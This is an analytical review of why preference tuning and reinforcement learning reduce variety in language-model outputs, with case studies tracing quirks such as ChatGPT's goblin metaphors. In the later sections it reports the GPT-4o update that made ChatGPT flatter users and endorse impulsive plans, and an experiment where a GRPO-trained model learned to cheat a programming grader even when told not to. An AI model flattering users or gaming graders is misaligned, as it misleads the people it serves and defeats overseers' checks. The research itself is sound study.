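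Definitions of collapse differ too. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every response the reference model could write keeps a probability above zero. A model can meet this definition and still tell the same joke 99.99% of the time.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the labels. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, and to judge it more truthful. Zhang and colleagues propose that raters therefore favour conventional answers, which they call typicality bias. They measure how typical a response is by its log-probability under a pretrained model, and write the reward as

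$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term, which cancels.)

To estimate $\alpha$, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to predict which response people had rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful.

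This is good evidence that helpfulness ratings rise with typicality, but responses matched on correctness can still differ in other ways. The more typical response may also be clearer or longer. It may be longer because models assign higher probability to tokens later in a response, which raises the average log-probability per token. The regression has no term for length.

Zhang and colleagues also checked how often five pretrained models gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7% across four datasets. The paired responses weren't matched on quality, and GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets, so this check is weaker evidence about human taste.

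Putting the biased reward into the closed-form optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Among equally useful responses, tuning raises the reference model's probabilities to a power greater than one. If $\alpha = 0.57$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 6.7. If the reference model produces one joke twice as often as another equally useful joke, the tuned model produces it about 100 times as often as the other.

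That calculation overstates the effect, because Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total log-probability. For two jokes of 20 tokens each, the equivalent weight on the total is $0.57/20$, or about 0.03. The exponent is then 1.3, and the ratio rises only from 2 to about 2.4.

The bias can still matter where responses differ more in typicality. At $\beta = 0.1$, odds of 1.42 are raised to the tenth power, which gives about 33. Tuning would then push the model strongly towards conventional text, but it could raise the probability of many different conventional responses. The loss of variety therefore depends on how many such responses there are, which the estimate of $\alpha$ doesn't measure.

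### What prompting recovers

If tuning has concentrated the model on its most typical answer to a request, a different request might elicit its other answers. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for five responses and the probability of each, a method they call verbalized sampling. They reason that a model asked for one joke will tend to give the most typical joke, but that the most typical answer to a request for a distribution of jokes is a varied set.

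They compared this with asking for one response at a time and with asking for a plain list. The table gives the variety in meaning out of 100, averaged across their models.

| | One at a time | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a plain list accounts for most of the gain, from 59% for stories to 89% for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers. The stated probabilities do seem to help when the aim is to match a particular distribution. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to name US states, its stated probabilities were much closer to the states' frequencies in a large web corpus (KL divergence 0.14) than the answers from a plain list were (0.44).

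They also followed Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, through its training stages. With ordinary requests, the variety score fell from 22.5 in the pretrained model to 5.3 after DPO. Verbalized sampling kept it at about 15, two-thirds of the original. The tuned model could evidently still produce much of the variety that was missing from its responses to ordinary requests.

However, this recovery doesn't show whether the labels or the objective caused the collapse. The argument for the method requires only that the model has collapsed onto the reference model's most likely answer. An objective that caused this collapse with neutral labels would produce a model that responded to the new prompt in the same way.

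### When the optimum is already concentrated

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of variety to the objective. They count a policy as varied only if it gives every high-reward response a high probability, and ask whether the optimal policy does so. Under the optimal policy, the odds between two responses are their odds under the reference model times $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in their rewards.

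Suppose a model has to write either "1" or "2". Before training, it writes "1" 60% of the time, "2" 20% of the time, and something invalid otherwise. If both valid answers earn a reward of 1 and invalid ones earn 0, then at the optimum for a small $\beta$ the model writes almost nothing invalid and still writes "1" three times as often as "2", about 75% and 25% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ further doesn't change that ratio.

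If "1" gets 0.1 more reward than "2", the ratio rises from 3 to about 8 at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.001$, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, it exceeds $10^{43}$.

If the reward for "2" is instead 0.1 higher, the two answers are equally likely at $\beta = 0.1/\log 3$, or about 0.09. As $\beta$ falls from well above that value to well below it, the dominant answer changes from "1" to "2". Both answers have a substantial share only in a narrow range of $\beta$, and a different pair of answers would need a different range.

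When good answers get unequal rewards, the optimum amplifies any small lean in the labels. When they get equal rewards, it keeps all the variety the reference model had among them, and it fails GX-Chen and colleagues' standard only if the reference model was already lopsided. So the formula explains why tuning doesn't add variety among equally rewarded answers, but not why tuning should remove it.

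Yet training did remove the variety in their experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random, and a program gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up always giving the same answer. Most settled on "1", which the starting model favoured. The others settled on "2", even though the optimum under equal rewards would still favour "1".

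The conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* concludes that the objective causes collapse regardless of which algorithm optimises it. The runs that settled on "2" are evidence against this being the full explanation, because they did not end at the optimum.

### Correcting the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues correct the target with a method called MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation). It picks a threshold for a good answer and, among the good answers in each batch, finds the one the reference model thinks most likely, $z$. Every good answer $y$ then gets the reward

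$$r(z) + \beta\,\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big].$$

In the example, "2" gets a bonus of $0.1\times\log 3 = 0.11$ at $\beta = 0.1$, which is just enough to make the optimum 50:50. In the real task, many MARA runs learned to give the two numbers almost equally often while still getting the format right.

Results on open-ended chat were more mixed. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against a reward model and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave to each test prompt. The starting model averaged 4.01, ordinary GRPO 3.96, and the two versions of MARA 4.14 and 4.62. The MARA models also scored higher with a second reward model that wasn't used in training. But variety in meaning, measured with embeddings, fell from 0.220 before training to 0.193 or lower with every method. In a drug-design task, MARA found about 4% more distinct high-scoring molecules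 than the standard method at the lower of two score thresholds, while the molecules' structural variety changed little.

MARA's bonus has the same form as typicality bias with the sign reversed. For good answers, it gives the same optimum as labels from raters who judge them all equally useful but have a typicality weight of $\alpha = -\beta$. It also replaces the good answers' earlier reward, including any part that came from raters preferring familiar text. We therefore can't tell from its success on chat whether the labels or the objective had reduced variety. The number task is more informative because it involved no raters.

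*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a related correction that divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. This gives rare good outcomes more weight in training, and the policy learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

### How training can miss a varied optimum

Training can still lead to one answer even when several answers earn equal rewards. In basic policy-gradient training, the expected gradient on an answer's logit equals the answer's current probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. In the example with 60% "1", 20% "2" and 20% invalid, the average reward is 0.8, so the gradient is $0.6\times0.2 = 0.12$ for "1" and $0.2\times0.2 = 0.04$ for "2". The logit for "1" rises faster because the model samples "1" more often.

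If training follows these pushes in small steps without a KL penalty, by the time invalid answers have fallen to 1%, "1" has 90% of the probability and "2" has 9%. When invalid answers reach 0.1%, the split is 97% to 3%. A KL penalty would eventually restore the ratio of 3 to 1, but its effect is weak when $\beta$ is small. Random variation in which answers the model samples could also give "2" an early lead. A language model's answers share parameters, so the numbers would differ in a real run.

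*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses rewards of 0 or 1 in general. The ideal result is the filtered model, which is the starting model with its invalid answers removed and the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. Dymetman proves that the optimum approaches the filtered model as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero. On this account, however, a real model may be unable to represent the filtered model. It can easily repeat one valid answer instead, and at a small $\beta$ the objective rewards validity far more than closeness to the starting model.

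Dymetman's demonstration uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The policy conditions only on the previous token, so it can't check the third token against the first.

| β | What the trained policy writes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 in 37% of cases, the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases |
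| 0.1 | 000 in 97% of cases |
| 0.05 | 000 in 99.3% of cases |

The policy's limited memory explains why it stops producing most of the valid sequences. Repeating each token guarantees a match, which leaves only 000, 111 and 222. But limited memory doesn't explain why the policy then goes from three sequences to one. A policy that copies the previous token can keep all three in their original proportions. Such a policy is just as valid as one that only writes 000 and is closer to the starting model, so it scores higher at every $\beta$, but gradient ascent didn't find it.

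A policy can collapse even when it is able to represent the ideal distribution, though being unable to represent it may make collapse worse. Dymetman reports that a policy that could look back two tokens, and so could represent the filtered model exactly, also collapsed when $\beta$ was small, because the strong early push towards validity misdirected training. The number task is consistent with this, since a 3-billion-parameter model can surely represent a coin toss.

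Another explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's own text and so lets the policy omit good answers. Forward KL averages over the target's text and so penalises these omissions. GX-Chen and colleagues argue, however, that this contrast holds when a model is too simple to fit every peak of the target. A flexible model that reaches zero divergence matches the target whichever direction is used. In the number task, MARA gave more variety than ordinary training with either KL penalty.

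*Beyond Mode Collapse* adds a term that matches the policy to the rewards within each group of samples. On hard optimisation problems, this method scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. The improvement is weak evidence about which direction of KL causes the loss of variety, because the added term uses squared differences instead of forward KL and the score measures solution quality rather than variety.

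### Where in training variety disappears

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety after each stage of training in three lines of 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. The Think models learn to reason before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. The RL-Zero models go from pretraining to reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning or DPO. The table shows how much the average distance in meaning between answers over 15 tasks changed at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's figure.

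| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

In the first two lines, the largest loss came before any preference pair entered training, so neither raters' tastes nor the KL-regularised optimum can explain that part of the loss. Karouzos and colleagues point to the training examples. The Think models learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by only two other models, while the Instruct data came from more sources. The Instruct figure is a net loss because developers started that model from the fine-tuned Think model, and the broader data then restored some of the lost variety.

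DPO removed more variety from the Instruct models than from the Think models, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think models had little left to lose. This explains only part of the difference, because DPO also removed a larger share of the variety the Instruct models still had (about 37%, compared with about 11% for the Think models). The two sets of preference pairs also differed. Human raters didn't supply the main signal in either set. The developers took chosen answers from stronger models and rejected answers from weaker ones, and for Instruct they added pairs judged by GPT models. A human preference for familiar text therefore can't directly explain the loss, although the stronger models' answers may also have been more conventional. The squeezing effect, in which DPO moves probability to tokens that are already likely, could have contributed even if the chosen answers were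 no more conventional than the rejected ones.

The RL-Zero result shows that reinforcement learning with checked answers does not always cause a general collapse in variety. But each RL-Zero model was trained on a limited range of problems, and the average includes many tasks outside that range. On school mathematics, where nearly every problem has one dominant method, the Instruct model's reinforcement-learning stage alone removed 37% of the pretrained model's variety.

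Some of the loss is an improvement, because a pretrained model's answers vary partly by being wrong in different ways, and training it to be right removes that variety. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again among correct answers only. On IFEval, 83% of the drop remained, so most of it was a real loss of variety, but on a set of simple programming problems only 38% remained. Creative writing has no correct answers to filter by. Judges preferred the tuned models' stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, even though the tuned models' stories were much more alike.

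Suppressing the reasoning that the Think models produce before answering lowered their accuracy on hard tasks but left the variety of their final answers almost unchanged, so the reasoning format didn't cause the loss of variety. All these samples used a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens and probably makes every model look less varied than it would at 1.0.

### Where the predictions differ

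Raising $\beta$ should preserve variety on nearly every account given here, so it can't tell them apart. Two other tests can.

| | Equal rewards for all good answers | Labels neutral on typicality |
|---|---|---|
| Raters favour familiar text | The reference model's ratios survive | Variety survives among equally useful answers |
| The optimum is concentrated | The reference model's ratios survive | Small differences in usefulness still pick a winner at small β |
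| Training misses the optimum | One answer can take over | One answer can take over |
| Evidence | One answer took over in nearly every ordinary run on the number task | Zhang and colleagues ran no such training |

The number task shows that collapse can happen without raters or any difference in reward, though raters may still contribute to it elsewhere. A follow-up could start from a model that already gives a valid number every time, which would remove the early push created by eliminating invalid answers. If that push is the main cause of collapse, the two numbers should keep roughly their original shares.

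To test the labels, researchers could take real preference pairs of similar length and reweight them so that the response with the higher probability under the reference model wins half the time, however large the difference in probability. They would then run DPO on the original and the reweighted pairs, using the same loss and the same fine-tuned starting model. If typicality bias causes much of the collapse, the model trained on the reweighted pairs should keep clearly more variety. A third run could use simulated raters who favour unusual text, with $\alpha = -\beta$. The closed-form optimum would then spread probability evenly over equally useful answers, so any remaining concentration among them would have to come from the training process.

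## Tracing a quirk in a deployed model

Researchers can reweight the labels and retrain a model if it is small and open. For a commercial assistant, repeating a full training run to explain one odd habit may cost too much, and developers usually change many parts of training between releases. They have to work mostly from saved versions of the model, reward scores, training files and logs of its answers. This evidence can rule out many explanations, but it rarely isolates one cause as clearly as a training run with a single change.

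### Goblins in ChatGPT

The most detailed public example is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why ChatGPT kept putting goblins and other creatures into its metaphors. In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" had risen 52%.

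The count shows that ChatGPT had started using the word more often, not just that people had started noticing it. The increase could have come from a change in the model or in its users, who might have been asking more about fantasy games. Giving the old and new models the same prompts would separate these explanations. The count also doesn't show when the habit began, which OpenAI thinks may have been before GPT-5.1.

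Goblins became more common again with GPT-5.4, this time mostly in responses from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which added instructions to be playful and enthusiastic. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI points out that a general trend in internet text should have spread more evenly. But the model could have learned from web text that nerdy people joke about goblins, in which case the instructions alone would lead it to mention them. Users who choose a nerdy assistant may also bring up goblins more often themselves.

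OpenAI next compared the rewards for answers the model had written during reinforcement learning, matching those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward for encouraging the Nerdy style stood out, scoring the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The smallest number of datasets that could give this percentage is 21, with the creature answers scoring higher in 16. If the reward favoured neither kind of answer and the datasets were independent, creature answers would score higher in at least 16 of 21 datasets about 1% of the time.

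Comparing answers to the same task rules out the explanation that answers mentioning creatures scored well because they came from easier or more playful tasks. It doesn't show that the reward responded to the word itself, because the answers with goblins may have been livelier throughout, and the reward was supposed to favour liveliness. Replacing each mention of a goblin with an ordinary image and scoring the answer again would test this. Training would make goblins more common in either case, but a developer who removed only the word might leave the underlying preference in place.

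The 76.2% also doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. A small advantage could be enough, because training can amplify it. However, reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model already writes sometimes, so the audit explains why mentions of goblins increased but not how they started.

About a third of the goblin mentions appeared outside the Nerdy setting, where this reward didn't apply. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, so the habit wasn't growing only when the prompt was present. We would also expect this result if training raised the log-odds of goblin mentions by the same amount everywhere. For example, the rate might triple from 2% to 6% with the prompt and from 0.02% to 0.06% without it.

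OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training. A separate cause acting under both conditions, such as another reward or a batch of examples full of creatures, would also produce parallel curves. The reward audit makes transfer more likely, but the direct test, which OpenAI does not report running, would be to remove the Nerdy reward, keep everything else the same and see whether both curves flattened.

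A rewarded habit could also spread through reused answers, because developers often train a new model on answers written by an earlier one. If those answers contain the habit, the new model becomes more likely to repeat it. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. This finding shows that the habit could spread this way, but not how much the reused answers contributed. OpenAI doesn't report how many examples there were, or how many it would have expected without the habit.

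GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality after release, yet it mentioned these creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, so the released model's habit didn't depend on that personality's prompt. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so both the reward and the reused answers remain possible explanations.

OpenAI's repairs don't separate the two causes either. Withdrawing the Nerdy personality in March 2026 reduced mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking, which confirms that the personality's prompt had been bringing out many of them. For later training, OpenAI removed the faulty reward and filtered out examples containing creature words. If the next model doesn't mention goblins, that won't show which change was needed.

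### Is a faulty reward data or objective?

The reward is part of the objective in the reinforcement-learning formula, but developers often train it on preference labels, so its faults come from the data. Shapira and colleagues attribute any systematic bias in such a reward to the feedback it was trained on, although the base model can also be responsible. Other rewards come from a language model following written grading instructions, without preference labels. OpenAI doesn't explain how it built the Nerdy reward.

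It is more useful to ask which replacement would remove the habit. If new preference labels would stop the reward from favouring goblins, the quirk comes from the data. If rewording the grading instructions would do it, the cause is neither the preference labels nor the loss. In both cases, switching from PPO to GRPO while keeping the reward probably wouldn't help, because any algorithm that maximises that reward would push the model towards goblins. The evidence therefore points to what OpenAI rewarded more than to the formula it used to learn from the reward.

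### Why the habit spread

Even a full account of the reward wouldn't explain why goblins appeared without the Nerdy prompt. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this spread in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* by fine-tuning small models on answers that mentioned goblins. They changed only the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation.

After training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others. The habit spread much less to other prompts when the training prompt described a specific character, unless the model had already learned the habit without a system prompt. The table averages the results over three character prompts.

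| Goblin training | Answers with goblins under the character prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under the character prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then under the character prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The first round of training accounts for much of the spread in the last row, but the second round still added 22 percentage points under the other prompts. Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that the effects of training spread widely when training changes this default. In 120 fine-tuned models covering four behaviours, habits stayed narrower when the training prompt moved the model's internal state further from its default. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

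One of the prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy instructions. After a model was trained under that prompt alone, goblins appeared about 62 percentage points more often under it than under other prompts. This fits poorly with the simple explanation that the habit spread from Nerdy training alone, and makes it more plausible that earlier training or reused answers contributed. But Zhao and colleagues used supervised examples for this test, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which can spread habits widely. In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on programming problems with a grader it could cheat. The model learned to cheat under a programmer prompt. It then cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that told it not to.

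Changing the loss can limit where a habit appears without removing it. Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty that kept the model's answers close to the original ones when there was no system prompt. Goblin mentions fell from 39.4% to 4.5% under other prompts but rose slightly under the training prompt, from 56.0% to 61.0%. The training examples created the habit, and the loss determined how far it spread. An engineer who looked only at answers given without the training prompt could easily blame the loss for the whole quirk.

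### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI had less evidence a year earlier, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Within days, OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described several changes that may have combined to cause it.

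The update had changed how training used user feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

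Adding a reward can reverse a model's preference if the new reward has enough weight. Suppose the main reward gives a flattering answer 1 point less than an honest one, and user ratings give it 2 points more. With weights of 0.8 on the main reward and 0.2 on the ratings, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it scores 0.2 points higher, even though each reward still gives both answers the same scores as before. The ratings are data and the weights are part of the objective, so this quirk would be an interaction between the two.

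OpenAI usually tests such adjustments separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial. Separate tests can't reveal an interaction between changes. Testing every combination of three changes would take eight versions of the model, including the old one. Removing one change at a time from the full update requires fewer versions, but it can also mislead. If either of two changes is enough to cause sycophancy, removing only one will have no effect, so neither will appear to be a cause.

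OpenAI withdrew the whole update, so the public evidence is only a comparison of two versions. It supports the conclusion that something in the update made the model more sycophantic, but not OpenAI's view of which parts did so. The comparison came late because OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. Its other behavioural tests and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no measurement to confirm it. Mentions of goblins were easier to investigate because a program can count them in old logs.

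### Comparing checkpoints

Checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, can narrow the search further. Developers give each checkpoint the same prompts, with the same sampling settings, and find where the habit first increases. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) did this for fiction by having successive versions of a model continue stories by professional authors, users of public platforms and people responding to writing prompts. By the final stage, reinforcement learning on checked answers, the style differences between the model's continuations for the three groups were over 90% smaller than those in the human writing.

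A jump between two checkpoints shows when a habit grew, but not whether the data or the objective caused it, because supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning each use their own data and their own loss. A jump during DPO could come from the preference pairs, the DPO loss or both. It could also depend on an earlier stage. Zhao and colleagues, for example, found that earlier training made a later habit spread. The check that takes the least compute is to restart from the last checkpoint before the jump and repeat only that stage with one change.

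### Elias, Elara and the lighthouse

Searching the training data is another option when the data are public. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models using five simple requests such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. These words included the names Elias, Mara and Elara, jobs such as keeper and clockmaker, and "lighthouse", which alone appeared in just over half of the stories.

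One of the models was from the OLMo 3 family, whose training data anyone can inspect. Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in its post-training data, of which 3,053 contained at least one of the words. The share was 3.0% in the supervised data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement-learning data. They matched words without retraining the model, and concluded that the words were too rare in the data for their frequency to explain the habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), a later paper on overused names, therefore goes too far in calling this work an "end-to-end attribution" to the source documents.

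Their counts do contain a clue that the post-training data matter. The table gives the number of uses of each name per million words.

| | Fiction in the pretraining data | Stories in the post-training data | Stories written by the OLMo model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |

The model's favourite names rank in the same order as in the post-training stories and in the reverse of their order in the pretraining data. Elara is about twice as common as Elias in the post-training stories and seven times as common in the model's own stories. This is what we would expect if training amplified a skew in the data, though three names are a small sample. The names may also have entered the data through other models' outputs, in which case we would still need to explain why those models favoured them. OLMo's data can't directly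 explain the preferences of other companies' models, which had different favourites (Elias for Gemini and Mara for GPT-5.4 Mini).

The overall share of 3.9% may be a poor measure of what the model learned to write when given a short, open request for a story. Much of the post-training fiction was fan fiction, often about characters from cartoons and video games, while the lighthouse stories were concentrated in generic fiction. If the words were common in answers to short, open requests, imitation could explain more of the habit than the overall share suggests. Counting the words in only those answers would show whether they were.

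For DPO, the count also omits half of the evidence, because Hamilton and Mimno searched only the chosen answers. If 8% of the rejected stories also contained the words, the labels might have been neutral about them, whereas a figure of 2% would mean that the labels favoured them. Hamilton and Mimno suggest another explanation, which they haven't tested, that training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving lighthouse keepers as the safest choice. The decisive experiment would be to repeat the post-training without the 3,053 stories and compare the result with a run that removed the same number of random stories.

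However, removing words may not restore variety. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues told models to avoid a list of overused names, the models started overusing other names. That experiment changed the prompt, not the training data, but filtering could have the same weakness. OpenAI had to expand its search from goblins and gremlins to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also considered frogs, but found that most mentions of them were legitimate.

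### Estimating the influence of a preference pair

A word search is little help with sycophancy, which has no fixed vocabulary. Influence functions instead estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied them to reward models. The influence of a preference pair $d$ is

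$$I(d) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(d),$$

where $\ell(d)$ is the loss on that pair and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the loss on a set of test pairs that represent the desired behaviour. $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the training loss. If the model had only one parameter, the formula would multiply the two slopes, divide by the curvature and reverse the sign. A positive influence means that giving the pair more weight would make the model worse on the test pairs.

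Min and colleagues tested the method by planting biases in 15,000 pairs from the HH data. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers in one version, and 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers in another. For length, their test set contained pairs whose chosen answer was short and helpful. A random flipped pair had a higher influence score than a random unflipped pair 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy, compared with 50% expected by chance.

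They then applied the length test to the original labels. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most harmful pairs mislabelled, compared with 13 of a random 100. This makes the scores useful for deciding which pairs to read first, but they depend heavily on the test set. When Min and colleagues took the test pairs from a different dataset, HelpSteer2, the 80% fell to 62%.

The estimates also have errors that are hard to see from the scores alone. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with language models, and the Hessian is so large that researchers have to approximate it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) tested three approximations. They first removed the training sentences with a particular property and confirmed that a retrained model no longer learned it. They then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring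 sentences had that property. With the best method, the share ranged from 30% to 86% for four grammatical patterns and was at most 35% for facts. For the pattern with 30%, keyword search found relevant sentences every time. These were small models in pretraining, so the percentages may not carry over to preference pairs.

Many of the other high-scoring sentences were indirectly relevant, so they weren't all mistakes. Redundancy is a more serious problem for tracing quirks. If a thousand examples teach a model to mention goblins, removing any one changes almost nothing, and each may get a low score even though the group causes the habit. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces how models learn grammar, warns of this and checks its own estimates by training 270 small models with different groups of data removed. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution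 Methods* (2026) adds that different methods can give different results, so someone could pick the method that supports the conclusion they want.

Influence scores can't show that a quirk comes from the data. They rank the preference pairs under a fixed loss, so some pairs will rank highest even if that loss would produce the quirk with any labels. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) makes the related point that a pair's value depends on the model, the training settings and the objective as well as on the pair itself.

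The scores are most useful for choosing a small experiment. Min and colleagues flipped the labels of the most harmful pairs, retrained the reward model and found that its accuracy improved on the test sets for concise and less sycophantic answers. Those sets had guided the choice of pairs, so some improvement was likely. A stronger test would be to train a policy with the corrected reward model and compare it, on new prompts, with a policy whose reward model was retrained after flipping the same number of randomly selected labels.
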